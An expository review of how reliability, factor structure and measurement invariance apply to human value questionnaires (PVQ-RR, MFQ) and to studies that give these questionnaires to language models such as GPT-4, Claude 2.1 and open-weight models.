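# Reliability and factor structure of human value questionnaires answered by language models

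## What reliability, factor structure and measurement invariance mean

Psychologists measure personal values with questionnaires in which people rate a few dozen short statements. Researchers combine the ratings of related statements into scores, each for something that people care about to different degrees, such as security, fairness or power. Before trusting the scores, psychologists check the questionnaire on large samples of people for three properties. Reliability, or more exactly internal consistency, means that the ratings combined into one score rise and fall together across respondents. Factor structure is the way the statements group together, and the groups should match the separate values in the theory. Measurement invariance means that the statements work the same way in different populations, so that researchers can compare, say, Poles with Brazilians.

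In recent years researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Models complete the questionnaires easily, and the scoring rules turn their answers into numbers, but those numbers do not necessarily mean what they mean for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a value, but a zero would not mean that the robot had died. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, use the term construct equivalence for the question of whether "values" or "personality" means the same thing in a model as in a person. The statistics that psychologists developed for human respondents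 can answer part of this question, if one knows what each statistic measures and what data it requires.

### Two questionnaires and their scores

Most of the work on values in language models uses one of two instruments. One is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory arranges values in a circle, where neighbouring values such as hedonism and stimulation are compatible and opposite values such as stimulation and security conflict. The revised version of the questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, has 57 items, three for each of 19 values. Each item is one sentence about an imaginary person, such as "It is important to her to care for nature", a universalism–nature item quoted in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*. Respondents rate how much the person is like them from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Schwartz and Cieciuch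 (2021) explain in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* that two of the six options express dissimilarity and four express similarity because people tend to see caring about values as socially desirable and so choose answers near the upper end.

The items never use the word "value". Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, explains that this format assumes people can recognise their values by comparing themselves with somebody else, even if they have never put those values into abstract words. It is much less clear what a language model compares the described person with when it rates her as "like me".

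The second instrument is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ-30 (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008). It covers five "foundations" of moral judgment (Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Purity) with six items each. In the first half, respondents rate from 0 to 5 how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as the Care item "Whether or not someone was cruel". In the second half, they rate from 0 to 5 how much they agree or disagree with statements such as "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue". The form also includes two unscored items to catch inattentive respondents, one of which is about the moral relevance of being good at math.

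The MFQ-30 score for a foundation is either the sum of its six answers, from 0 to 30, or their average, from 0 to 5. Someone who answers the Care items with 4, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2 gets 23, or 3.8 per item. Graham, Haidt and Nosek put the average politically moderate American at 20.2, or 3.4 per item. A higher answer to any item raises the score.

Researchers score a value on the PVQ-RR by averaging the respondent's three answers for it. They often then centre the score by subtracting the respondent's average answer over the whole questionnaire. Suppose one respondent answers the three nature items with 5, 6 and 4 and has an overall average of 4.1, while another answers 3, 4 and 2 and has an overall average of 2.1. Their raw scores are 5.0 and 3.0, but both have a centred score of 0.9 because they rate nature equally far above their own averages. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients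 with mental disorders*, a study with a 21-item version, gives such differences in how high people answer on the scale as the reason for centring. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, score language models in the same way before comparing the models' ranking of values with the human one.

After centring, each respondent's 19 value scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value forces lower scores on others, and some negative correlations between values result from the arithmetic alone. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), therefore gives separate instructions for analyses that should use centred scores and those that should not.

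### Cronbach's alpha

Reliability is a broad word. Ye and colleagues apply it to results that stay stable across time, contexts and raters. Cronbach's alpha, which according to Schwartz and Cieciuch remains in wide use in spite of criticism, covers a narrower matter: how far the items of one subscale move together across respondents in a single administration. For a subscale of $k$ items,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

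where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$ across respondents, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance across respondents of the total of all $k$ answers.

Alpha depends on the sum of the item variances divided by the variance of their total. When the items are unrelated, the two are equal, so the fraction is 1 and alpha is 0. When the items rise and fall together, each pair adds twice its covariance to the variance of the total, so the fraction shrinks and alpha rises toward 1. For example, if three items, as in a PVQ-RR value, each have variance 1 and any two correlate at 0.5, the item variances sum to 3 and the variance of the total is 3 + 3 × (2 × 0.5) = 6. Alpha is then 3/2 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75.

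With six such items, as in an MFQ-30 foundation, and the same correlation of 0.5, the variance of the total rises to 21 and alpha to 0.86. Alpha is higher only because there are more items, not because they are more strongly correlated. A fixed threshold is therefore harder for short subscales to meet, and Schwartz and Cieciuch ask only for an alpha above 0.60 from their three-item values, which corresponds to an average inter-item correlation of one third. Alpha can also fall below zero. Three items with pairwise correlations of −0.2 have an alpha of −1, a sign that respondents who agree with one item tend to reject the others.

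A high alpha does not establish that the items measure one thing. Suppose a six-item subscale consists of two blocks of three, where items correlate at 0.8 within a block and not at all between blocks. Its alpha would be 0.74, nearly the same as that of the three items above, even though it measures two unrelated things. A high alpha also does not show that the items measure the intended thing. Anything that raises some respondents' answers and lowers others' across the whole subscale will increase alpha, including a habit of agreeing with items regardless of their content.

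A test is valid if its score reflects the intended attribute. Sühr and colleagues adopt a strict definition, under which the attribute must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in test results. Alpha doesn't show whether either condition holds.

### The factor model and its fit

Factor analysis goes further than alpha, because it starts from an explicit hypothesis about what produces the answers. In the simplest case, one unobserved variable lies behind all the items of a subscale:

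$$x_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a respondent's answer to item $i$, and $\xi$ is the factor, for instance how much the respondent cares about nature. The intercept $\nu_i$ is the expected answer when the factor is zero, the loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the expected answer rises when the factor rises by one unit, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, meaning everything that affects only this item.

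Sühr and colleagues illustrate a loading with a personality inventory item that measures open-mindedness, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, it loads at 0.60 on open-mindedness and between −0.03 and 0.22 on the other four traits. With standardised answers, the square of a loading is the share of the item's variance that the factor explains, here 36%. Under the factor model, if two items share only the factor, their covariance equals the product of their loadings times the variance of the factor. The three items in the alpha example, which correlate with each other at 0.5, fit a single factor on which each loads at 0.71.

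Confirmatory factor analysis tests such predictions. The researcher decides in advance which items load on which factors. Software then estimates the loadings and compares the covariances between items that they imply with the covariances in the data. Two indices summarise the misfit. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline in which no items correlate. A CFI of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means no misfit beyond chance. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) adjusts the misfit for the number of respondents and the degrees of freedom, which are the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters. For RMSEA, 0 is best. Schwartz and Cieciuch accept a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.08.

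A model can pass on RMSEA and fail on CFI when the answers have little shared variation. Suppose 501 respondents answer 12 items, and a four-factor model with 48 degrees of freedom leaves a misfit of 100 beyond chance. RMSEA is $\sqrt{100/(48 \times 500)}$, or 0.065. If the baseline model, which assumes no correlations between items, has a misfit of 1,000 beyond chance, CFI is 1 − 100/1,000 = 0.90, and the four-factor model passes on both indices. If the items hardly correlate, the baseline misfit may be only 200. RMSEA then stays at 0.065, but CFI drops to 0.50. A study that reports only one index therefore doesn't show whether the model would pass on the other.

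The fit of a one-factor model cannot be tested on a three-item subscale alone. Three items have three variances and three covariances, and the model estimates three loadings and three noise variances, which leaves zero degrees of freedom. The model therefore fits perfectly whatever the data, as *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* notes for the PVQ-RR, which measures each value with three items. Schwartz and Cieciuch instead fit several neighbouring values together and check whether the model separates them.

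### Three levels of invariance

Suppose that the factor model fits in two groups. A researcher who wants to compare their scores must still show that the items relate to the factor in the same way in both. The full requirement, which Sühr and colleagues take from a 1993 definition by Meredith, is

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every group $g$ and every level $y$ of the factor. In words: respondents who care equally about nature must have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In practice researchers test weaker conditions one after another, each adding a constraint to the one before.

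| Level | Equal across groups | What one may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factors | The general structure; no scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How a value relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

Unequal loadings distort comparisons of differences and covariances between groups. If the nature items have a loading of 1.0 in one country and 0.5 in another, a one-unit difference in concern for nature changes the nature score by one point in the first country and half a point in the second. The covariance between the nature score and, say, recycling will then be half as large in the second country, even if concern for nature has the same relation to recycling in both. Unequal intercepts distort comparisons of average scores. If all three nature items have an intercept of 3.5 in one group and 4.5 in the other,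 the second group will score one point higher on average even if both groups care equally about nature.

The tests compare the fit of successive models. Following published cut-offs, Schwartz and Cieciuch accept metric invariance if requiring equal loadings lowers the CFI by no more than 0.01 relative to the configural model and raises either the RMSEA by no more than 0.015 or the SRMR, another measure of misfit, by no more than 0.03. They consider scalar invariance so demanding that they did not expect to find it across 49 cultural groups. Without scalar invariance, differences between countries in average scores may not be meaningful, according to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*.

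Schwartz and Cieciuch also hold that metric invariance suffices for comparing hierarchies, that is, the order in which groups rank their values. This is hard to derive from the equation, because a group's ranking depends on its average scores, which include the intercepts. If the intercepts of the power items are a point higher in one group, power moves up in that group's ranking even though nobody in it values power more. A researcher who compares rankings under metric invariance alone assumes that such shifts are small compared with the real differences between values. That may be reasonable for comparisons among people, but there is less reason to assume it when comparing people with language models, where studies often compare rankings.

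The levels of invariance also apply when one group is people and the other is a set of model answers. Saying that a model cares more about fairness than the average American involves comparing two means, which requires scalar invariance. Saying that a model's values have the same structure as human values requires a weaker level of invariance, but that level still has to be tested. If the test fails, Sühr and colleagues write, either the questionnaire does not work for models, or the trait works differently in them or is absent.

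### Where the variation between respondents comes from

All of these statistics are computed from variances and covariances across respondents. Psychologists get this variation easily because people differ. A language model that fills in the PVQ-RR once supplies a single row of 57 numbers. The numbers within that row may vary widely, with a 6 for caring and a 1 for dominance, but alpha depends on differences between rows. If the model fills in the form a hundred times and gives the same answers each time, every item variance is zero, and so is the variance of the total. Alpha is then undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. The correlations between items are also undefined because they have a standard deviation of zero in the denominator. Alpha therefore can't be calculated for a respondent who never changes an answer, even though that respondent is perfectly reliable in the everyday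 sense.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so its text is deterministic, as Ye and colleagues point out. When Rozen and colleagues gave the plain questionnaire to Google's Gemma 2 27B at temperature zero, some values had no variance, so their correlations with other values were undefined.

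More often, only some items are constant, and their effect on alpha is easier to miss. For example, two items with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.67. Adding a third item to which every respondent gives the same answer lowers alpha to 0.50, although the first two items are unchanged.

To get variation, studies of language models take one of three routes, and the routes differ in what the variation consists of.

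One way to get a sample of respondents is to run one model many times at a temperature above zero. Each run is a respondent, and respondents differ only through random draws from the model's own probabilities. The results depend heavily on how the researcher presents the items. If the model answers every item in a fresh conversation, the draws are independent, so the inter-item correlations are zero apart from chance and alpha is close to zero, however stable the model's preferences are. If the model answers all items in one conversation, its earlier answers can influence later ones, and a run that happens to begin with agreement may continue that way. When the items share a conversation, the factor is whatever carries over from one answer to the next.

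Sühr and colleagues ran the June 2023 version of GPT-4 through a 60-item personality inventory 100 times at a temperature of 1.0, keeping the previous answers in the conversation. Eighteen of the 60 items got the same answer in all 100 runs and had to be dropped from the analysis, which shows how little variance repeated runs can leave to analyse. The "inventive" item, which has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness in human data, had a loading of 0.25 in GPT-4's answers, so the factor explained about 6% of its variance instead of 36%. This comparison is an illustration more than a test, because the analysis extracted five components from a reduced set of items without formally comparing loadings, and the components may not be the same as those in the human data.

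On the second route, the researcher uses a persona prompt to tell the model whom to answer as, and counts each persona as a respondent. Rozen and colleagues tried several kinds of persona prompt and administered the PVQ-RR 300 times with each. Some prompts gave only a title and surname. Others gave an age, gender, occupation and hobby, or a short biography that the model had written beforehand. Value anchor prompts named a single value that the person holds, such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". At temperature zero, nearly all the variation comes from the prompts and how the model interprets them.

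Assigning personas in the prompt produces plenty of variance, but much of it comes from the personas the researcher chose. If the prompt describes a lover of nature and the model then rates all three nature items highly, the high alpha for universalism–nature shows that the model can play the part consistently. It doesn't show what the model favours without a persona. With the plain questionnaire, Rozen and colleagues found either negligible variance or inconsistent answers to items about the same value.

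The third route treats each model as one respondent. This comes closest to the human case because the respondents differ in how they were made, including their training data, size and the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It also raises the hardest sampling problem. Sühr and colleagues ask what a representative sample of language models would be. They cite a public leaderboard with some 4,500 models, but many of these descend from very few pre-trained models, so a large sample may contain only a few families and provide less independent evidence than its size suggests. The number of models also limits the analysis. Standard factor analysis of all 57 PVQ-RR items at once requires inverting their covariance matrix, which is impossible with fewer than 58 respondents. A researcher can easily write 300 personas, but there may not be 300 models distinct enough to count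 as separate respondents.

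## How well value questionnaires hold up among human respondents

Researchers can easily collect far more human respondents than items, which is harder with language models. The largest test of the PVQ-RR covered 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, who answered in 32 language versions between 2017 and 2020. Schwartz and Cieciuch got the data from researchers around the world, who had agreed to share it when they asked to use the questionnaire. Most of the groups are convenience samples, and they differ widely. For example, the South Koreans were 21 years old on average and the German-speaking Swiss 42. Schwartz and Cieciuch see this diversity as a strength, because it makes the same structure less likely to appear in every group.

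### The PVQ-RR in 49 cultural groups

The 19 values had an average alpha of 0.70, and 15 of them exceeded 0.60 in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Humility had the lowest average alpha, 0.47, and exceeded 0.60 in only four groups. For a three-item scale, an alpha of 0.47 corresponds to an average inter-item correlation of about 0.23. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that humility combines restraining oneself with putting others first, which very similar items may be unable to capture. They would accept the low alpha because the score may still predict attitudes and behaviour, which is a reasonable defence if researchers test those predictions.

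Schwartz and Cieciuch fitted four factor models, one for each broad region of the circle, because in a single model of all 19 values some items would also load on the factors of opposite values. The table shows how many groups reached an acceptable fit and the CFI for all 49 groups together at each level of invariance.

| Region (number of values) | Groups with CFI above 0.90 | Groups with RMSEA below 0.08 | Configural CFI | Metric CFI | Scalar CFI |
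|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence (6) | 48 | 49 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change (4) | 44 | 43 | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation (6) | 42 | 47 | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement (3) | 38 | 22 | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

The model fits worst for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and two kinds of power. Schwartz and Cieciuch attribute much of the misfit to wording. For example, the items about having ambitions and being successful are closer to each other than to the item about having people recognise one's achievements, so they share variance that the achievement factor doesn't explain. The model fitted in every group after they let the residuals of such pairs correlate and let a few items load on a second value. This is weaker evidence than a fit at the first attempt, because they chose the changes group by group after seeing the misfit.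 The original model also fitted worse in less developed countries, and they suspect that people distinguish less finely between kinds of self-interest when resources are scarce.

The other three regions reached metric invariance, although requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI for openness to change by 0.011, slightly more than the 0.01 cut-off. Self-enhancement came close only after two modifications. None of the four regions reached scalar invariance. Requiring equal intercepts lowered CFI by 0.07 to 0.12, far beyond the cut-off, so the PVQ-RR does not support comparisons of average scores across all 49 groups.

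Unequal intercepts are less likely to reverse the order of two values when their scores are far apart. In the median group, benevolence–caring scored 0.79 above respondents' own averages and power–dominance 1.40 below, so intercepts would have to shift by more than two points on a six-point scale to reverse that order. Achievement and face (protecting one's public image) had medians of 0.08 and 0.05, so a shift of about 0.03 points would swap them. If a model ranks benevolence last, unequal intercepts are therefore unlikely to explain how it differs from people, but a model that ranks face above achievement may not differ from people at all.

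Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the circular order of the values with multidimensional scaling, which places each value as a point on a plane so that values with highly correlated scores lie close together. They used centred scores and gave each group equal weight. All 19 values appeared in the order that the theory predicts. Centring forces some correlations to be negative but does not determine which ones, so the order is not an artefact of centring. The values were unevenly spaced, which does not contradict the theory because it specifies only their order.

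They then rotated each group's map to match the pooled one and compared the coordinates with Tucker's phi:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the positions of value $i$ on one dimension of the two maps, and phi is 1 when the positions are proportional. Phi exceeded 0.90 in all 49 groups on the dimension that separates social from personal values, and in 40 groups on the dimension that separates growth from self-protection. On the second dimension, it fell below 0.85 in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines. Even the questionnaire's best-supported property is therefore less clear in some human populations. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) supports the main result, finding that the questionnaire consistently measured the 19 values and the four broader ones in 9,590 Chinese respondents.

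### The short version in the European Social Survey

Large surveys rarely have room for the 57 items of the PVQ-RR. The European Social Survey, which interviews representative national samples every two years, uses 21, with two for each of ten values and a third for universalism. Schwartz and Cieciuch put the average alpha of these ten values at 0.57. With two items, that corresponds to an inter-item correlation of about 0.40, against 0.44 for the three-item values of the PVQ-RR, so most of the drop in alpha comes from having fewer items per value.

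Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested this version on 39,596 respondents in 20 countries. The ten-value model failed in every country, producing impossible covariances between values, a sign that some pairs correlated too strongly to be told apart. After merging these pairs, Davidov and colleagues were left with five to eight values, depending on the country. Of the 61 mergers, 59 joined neighbours on the circle, where the theory predicts blurred boundaries.

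For the joint analysis, Davidov and colleagues used seven values, combining power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. They also let four items load on a second value. The CFI was 0.91, both before and after they constrained the loadings to be equal across countries. It fell to 0.82 when they also constrained the intercepts, and they rejected scalar invariance, although the RMSEA was only 0.02.

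Comparisons between fewer countries can still work. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues reached an acceptable fit by freeing the intercepts of five items, which let them compare all seven values. Spaniards valued security more, by 0.91 points, and Danes valued hedonism more, by 0.40. Davidov (2008), in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, found scalar invariance between the survey's first two rounds within each of 19 countries. The same items in the same language thus gave comparable averages two years apart. This suggests that the problems between countries come more from differences in translation, culture or answering habits than from an instrument that is erratic everywhere.

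Davidov and colleagues also rejected the hypothesis that the covariances among the seven values were equal across the 20 countries. The items group into the same values in each country, but countries differ in how strongly opposite values conflict.

Researchers now use these data as a benchmark for comparing language models with people. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, gave ten commercial models questions from the survey's eleventh wave, including the 21 value items, and scored each model by how close its answers were to those of each respondent. They cite the metric invariance of the value items as an advantage over another widely used survey. But metric invariance supports comparing how values relate to other variables, while their score depends on the level of the answers. The score works as a measure of agreement in answers, but reading it as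 agreement in values would require scalar invariance, which the items did not reach even among Europeans.

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The MFQ has a weaker record. Graham, Nosek and colleagues presented the original evidence for its five foundations in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011), using answers given in English by visitors to a research website. Almost 95% of them lived in Western industrialised democracies. The table's first column shows the alphas from their work, as reported in *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action*, a protocol for a study of online donations. The second column comes from 840 people in the United States and India, surveyed by Atari, Haidt and colleagues for *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). The third shows the average inter-item correlation that the original alphas imply for six items of equal variance.

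| Foundation | Graham and colleagues | Atari and colleagues | Implied inter-item correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Fairness | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Loyalty | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Authority | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Purity | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

The MFQ's alphas look similar to the PVQ-RR's, but it needs twice as many items per subscale to reach them. Its Fairness items correlate with each other about as weakly as the humility items, the weakest set in the PVQ-RR. If those correlations stayed the same, cutting Fairness from six items to the four in the 20-item short form would lower its alpha from 0.65 to 0.55. In a Dutch sample, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* (2023) found alphas below 0.53 for all five short subscales. Shortening cannot explain Purity's low alpha, because it should have left that subscale near 0.78.

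According to Atari and colleagues, the five-factor model fitted the original data better than models with one or two factors, and studies in several other countries repeated this finding. But the model still fitted poorly in those studies, with fit indices well below the usual thresholds.

Atari and colleagues also point to a test of the short form on student samples in 27 countries. The researchers who ran it split the countries into three sets of nine, to revise the model on one set and check it on the next. In all nine countries of the first set, including the United States and Germany, the estimated correlation between at least two foundations was above 1. A true correlation can't exceed 1, and an estimate that does usually means that the model has more factors than the data can support.

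The researchers then pooled the answers from these nine countries and looked for the five factors closest to the original ones. Only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on their own foundation. The revised model ran without such errors in six of the next nine countries, but its CFI exceeded 0.90 only in Morocco. For those six countries combined, the CFI was 0.87, and it fell to 0.82 with loadings held equal across countries and to 0.62 with intercepts held equal. In the third set of countries, the same model ran only in Brazil and Singapore.

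The samples were modest, from 139 to 411 people per country, and everyone saw the items in the same order, which can inflate correlations between adjacent items. But two other questionnaires showed better invariance in the same data, so the samples are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

By contrast, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019) tested the short form in 30 societies and reported that the structure held in both Western and non-Western cultures. Atari and colleagues object that it sorted the societies into two blocs. In such a comparison, differences between countries within a bloc do not count against the model. They also cite a comparison of the full questionnaire between Iran and the United States, in which measurement invariance failed at the configural level and at both stricter levels.

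In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) kept the MFQ items and looked for a better structure. They found that none of the earlier models fitted adequately in a sample of 2,271 people. Their own model keeps Care and Fairness but divides the rest into five factors, separating loyalty to clan from loyalty to country, for example. It also includes a general factor that may partly reflect acquiescence, the habit of agreeing regardless of content. Acquiescence raises every MFQ score in both people and language models.

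The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has two kinds of items. Some ask how relevant a consideration is to moral judgment, and others ask how much people agree with a statement. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analyzed data from 464,229 people and found that their model fit much better when it allowed for the two formats. People's answers therefore depend partly on an item's format as well as on the foundation it belongs to.

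Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, which drops the relevance format and replaces Fairness with two foundations, Equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and Proportionality (rewards that match people's contributions). Aiming for six items per foundation, they cut the initial 116 items to 90, then 71, then 50 in successive studies. They removed items that loaded weakly on their foundation and some that repeated others. They conclude that the result is reliable and valid across 19 populations. To compare the populations, they used alignment, which tolerates some differences in loadings and intercepts and is therefore less strict than the tests the original questionnaire failed.

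Questionnaire developers keep items partly because people's answers to them correlate, so a good alpha in similar human samples is partly a result of that selection. This gives human respondents an advantage over language models, whose answers played no part in choosing the items.

### What "the human structure" refers to

The structure found in human answers to the PVQ-RR consists of the order of the 19 values around the circle and, for most of the values, similar loadings across populations. It does not include average scores, and the European results give no reason to expect equal correlations between values in every population. If a model's correlations differ from those of Americans, the difference is best compared with the difference between Americans and, say, Ghanaians. The human structure for the 21-item version has seven values, and model answers that merge power with achievement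 reproduce a human pattern, while those that merge power with universalism do not.

Researchers don't agree on a single factor structure for the MFQ in humans. Five-factor models usually fit better than one- or two-factor models but rarely fit well, and Zakharin and Bates needed seven factors. Many human samples therefore fail a five-factor test of the MFQ, just as a language model might. To learn something from a model's failure, a researcher needs human answers to the same items, analysed in the same way and with a similar number of respondents. Alpha should also be compared with human values. A Fairness alpha of 0.60 from model answers is close to what people produce, even though it misses the usual threshold of 0.70, but an alpha near zero would be far below the human values in the table.

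## The Moral Foundations Questionnaire answered by models

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, calculated alphas for the MFQ-30 answers of two models, the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Both models are now several generations old, so the scores are little evidence about current systems. The study is still worth examining closely because its reliability result appears in the literature in two opposite versions.

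### Repeated runs of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1

Nunes and colleagues tested whether models that endorse a value in the abstract also apply it to concrete cases, and they call a mismatch hypocrisy. They paired the MFQ-30 with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, 68 short scenes each depicting a violation of one foundation. In one Fairness scene, a student copies a classmate's answer sheet on a final exam. Respondents rate how wrong the act is from 1 to 5. The vignettes add a sixth foundation, Liberty, and split Care into emotional and physical harm, which makes seven subscales.

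In each run, the model answered both instruments in one conversation, with the items in shuffled order and instructions to return only numbers. The MFQ came first in 100 runs per model, and the vignettes came first in another 100. The temperature was 1.2 for GPT-4 and 0.85 for Claude. Llama 2 wrote so much around its answers that it exceeded its length limit, and Google's Gemini Pro returned only three usable outputs, so the study excluded both. Nunes and colleagues also discarded runs with the wrong number of answers and runs that failed the MFQ's two attention items. Their table lists 189 valid runs for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude.

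The table below shows alpha averaged over the foundations. The human answers come mainly from the study that introduced the vignettes. The last column shows the average inter-item correlation that each MFQ alpha implies for six items of equal variance.

| Respondents | MFQ-30 alpha | Vignettes alpha | Implied inter-item correlation, MFQ-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
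| Runs of Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

Nunes and colleagues plot each foundation's alpha but do not give the numbers. They report that Claude's MFQ answers were less consistent than the others' across the foundations. They found no significant differences between foundations, so no single subscale accounts for the gap.

In their abstract, Nunes and colleagues conclude that both models showed reasonable consistency compared with people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, cite the same study as finding "reasonable validity but low reliability". Neither summary matches the table. On the MFQ, GPT-4's alpha was above the human one and Claude's was far below it. Claude exceeds the conventional threshold of 0.70 only if one averages its five MFQ alphas with its seven vignette alphas, which gives 0.72.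 Nunes and colleagues also found validity lacking when they compared the two instruments.

Claude's alpha of 0.46 is low, but this does not mean that it contradicted itself. When the MFQ came first, Claude gave each of the 30 items the same answer in every valid run. When the vignettes came first, it did so for half of the items. Alpha is undefined for the MFQ-first runs alone because their answers don't vary, so the 0.46 comes from variation among the 59 valid runs in the other order and from any difference between the two orders.

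GPT-4's high alpha may partly reflect carry-over from earlier answers, because the model answered all the items in one conversation. Its MFQ alphas were lower when the vignettes came before the questionnaire, and in that order five of the 30 items got the same answer in every run.

Nunes and colleagues compared the instruments by using linear regression to predict each of the seven vignette scores from the five MFQ scores. The MFQ scores explained 17% to 38% of the variance in the vignette scores among people, 4% to 10% for Claude, and 1% to 6% for GPT-4. Among people, the matching foundation was always a significant predictor. Two of the 35 coefficients in GPT-4's regressions were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. For Claude, the MFQ Purity score predicted all seven vignette scores, including those for physical harm and cheating, and no other foundation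 predicted any of them at that level.

Nunes and colleagues conclude that both models are hypocrites. They suggest that the models may reproduce the answers that go together within one questionnaire without having the concepts that would connect answers across the two. But the regressions can't show this, because the respondents for each model are all runs of that model. Human scores on the two instruments correlate because people differ, and those who care more about purity condemn impure acts more strongly. Runs of one model differ only by random draws. Even a model with firm, coherent values would look like a hypocrite in this analysis, because it would give nearly the same answers each time, and the small random deviations on one instrument wouldn't be expected to correlate with those on the other. A better test would compare the MFQ and vignette scores of many different models.

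### Rewording the items and reversing the options

Jung and colleagues treat each model as a single respondent and test whether its answers stay stable under changes that should not matter. They tested 17 models: 15 open-weight models with between 1 billion and 123 billion parameters, plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Besides the MFQ-30, the models answered a sexism inventory and a racism scale. Jung and colleagues presented each item in a separate conversation at the model's default temperature and repeated everything with five random seeds.

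They measured reliability as the proportion of items to which a model gave exactly the same answer before and after a change, and made three kinds of change.

Rewording replaces each item with a paraphrase written by GPT-5 and corrected by two researchers. Since even a careful paraphrase can shift the meaning a little, Jung and colleagues also recruited 150 Americans to answer both versions, and kept 144 after attention checks. A model passes unless its consistency is low enough to make it an outlier among these people. This criterion is lenient, because a model can be less consistent than most people and still pass.

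Option reversal lists the answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" instead of the reverse, without changing the items. Each answer keeps its number, so a 5 still means strong agreement. The third change replaces the colon in "Your answer:" with a question mark. Jung and colleagues expect a consistency close to 1 for both changes. They rely on earlier research showing that the order of options hardly affects people, and did not test this on their own participants.

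The table shows the MFQ results for six of the models and the median of all 17.

| Model | Same answer after rewording | Same answer after reversing the options |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Median of 17 models | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Jung and colleagues judge the models' consistency after rewording (first column) acceptable, since every model was within the human range on the MFQ, and their consistency after reversal of the answer options (second column) poor. On this questionnaire, though, the two columns are similar. The median model changed about 11 of its 30 answers after rewording and 12 after reversal, and six models did better under reversal. The judgments differ mainly because Jung and colleagues apply a different standard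 to each test. People also change many answers when the wording changes, but they should change hardly any when only the order of the options changes.

Larger and newer models were not always more consistent under reversal. The larger Llama model was much more consistent than the smaller one, but Qwen 2.5 kept 45% of its answers in the 7-billion-parameter version and 47% in the 72-billion-parameter version. Consistency also depended on the questionnaire. After reversal, Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91% of its answers on the sexism inventory but 48% on the MFQ, possibly because it firmly rejects most sexist statements, while many of its moral ratings fall between two options and reversal can change them.

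The measure counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 0 to 5. A model could therefore change a third of its answers by one point each, some up and some down, and still have almost the same Care score. Some changes are also sampling noise, because the models ran at their default temperatures. The punctuation test gives a rough estimate of this noise, since a question mark doesn't change the content. Most models kept at least three quarters of their answers in that test, so noise explains some of the instability under reversal but probably not all of it.

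The proportion of unchanged answers also differs from alpha in that it does not compare one Care item with another. A model that gives a 4 to every item would be perfectly consistent under rewording, but it would not distinguish cruelty from disrespect for authority.

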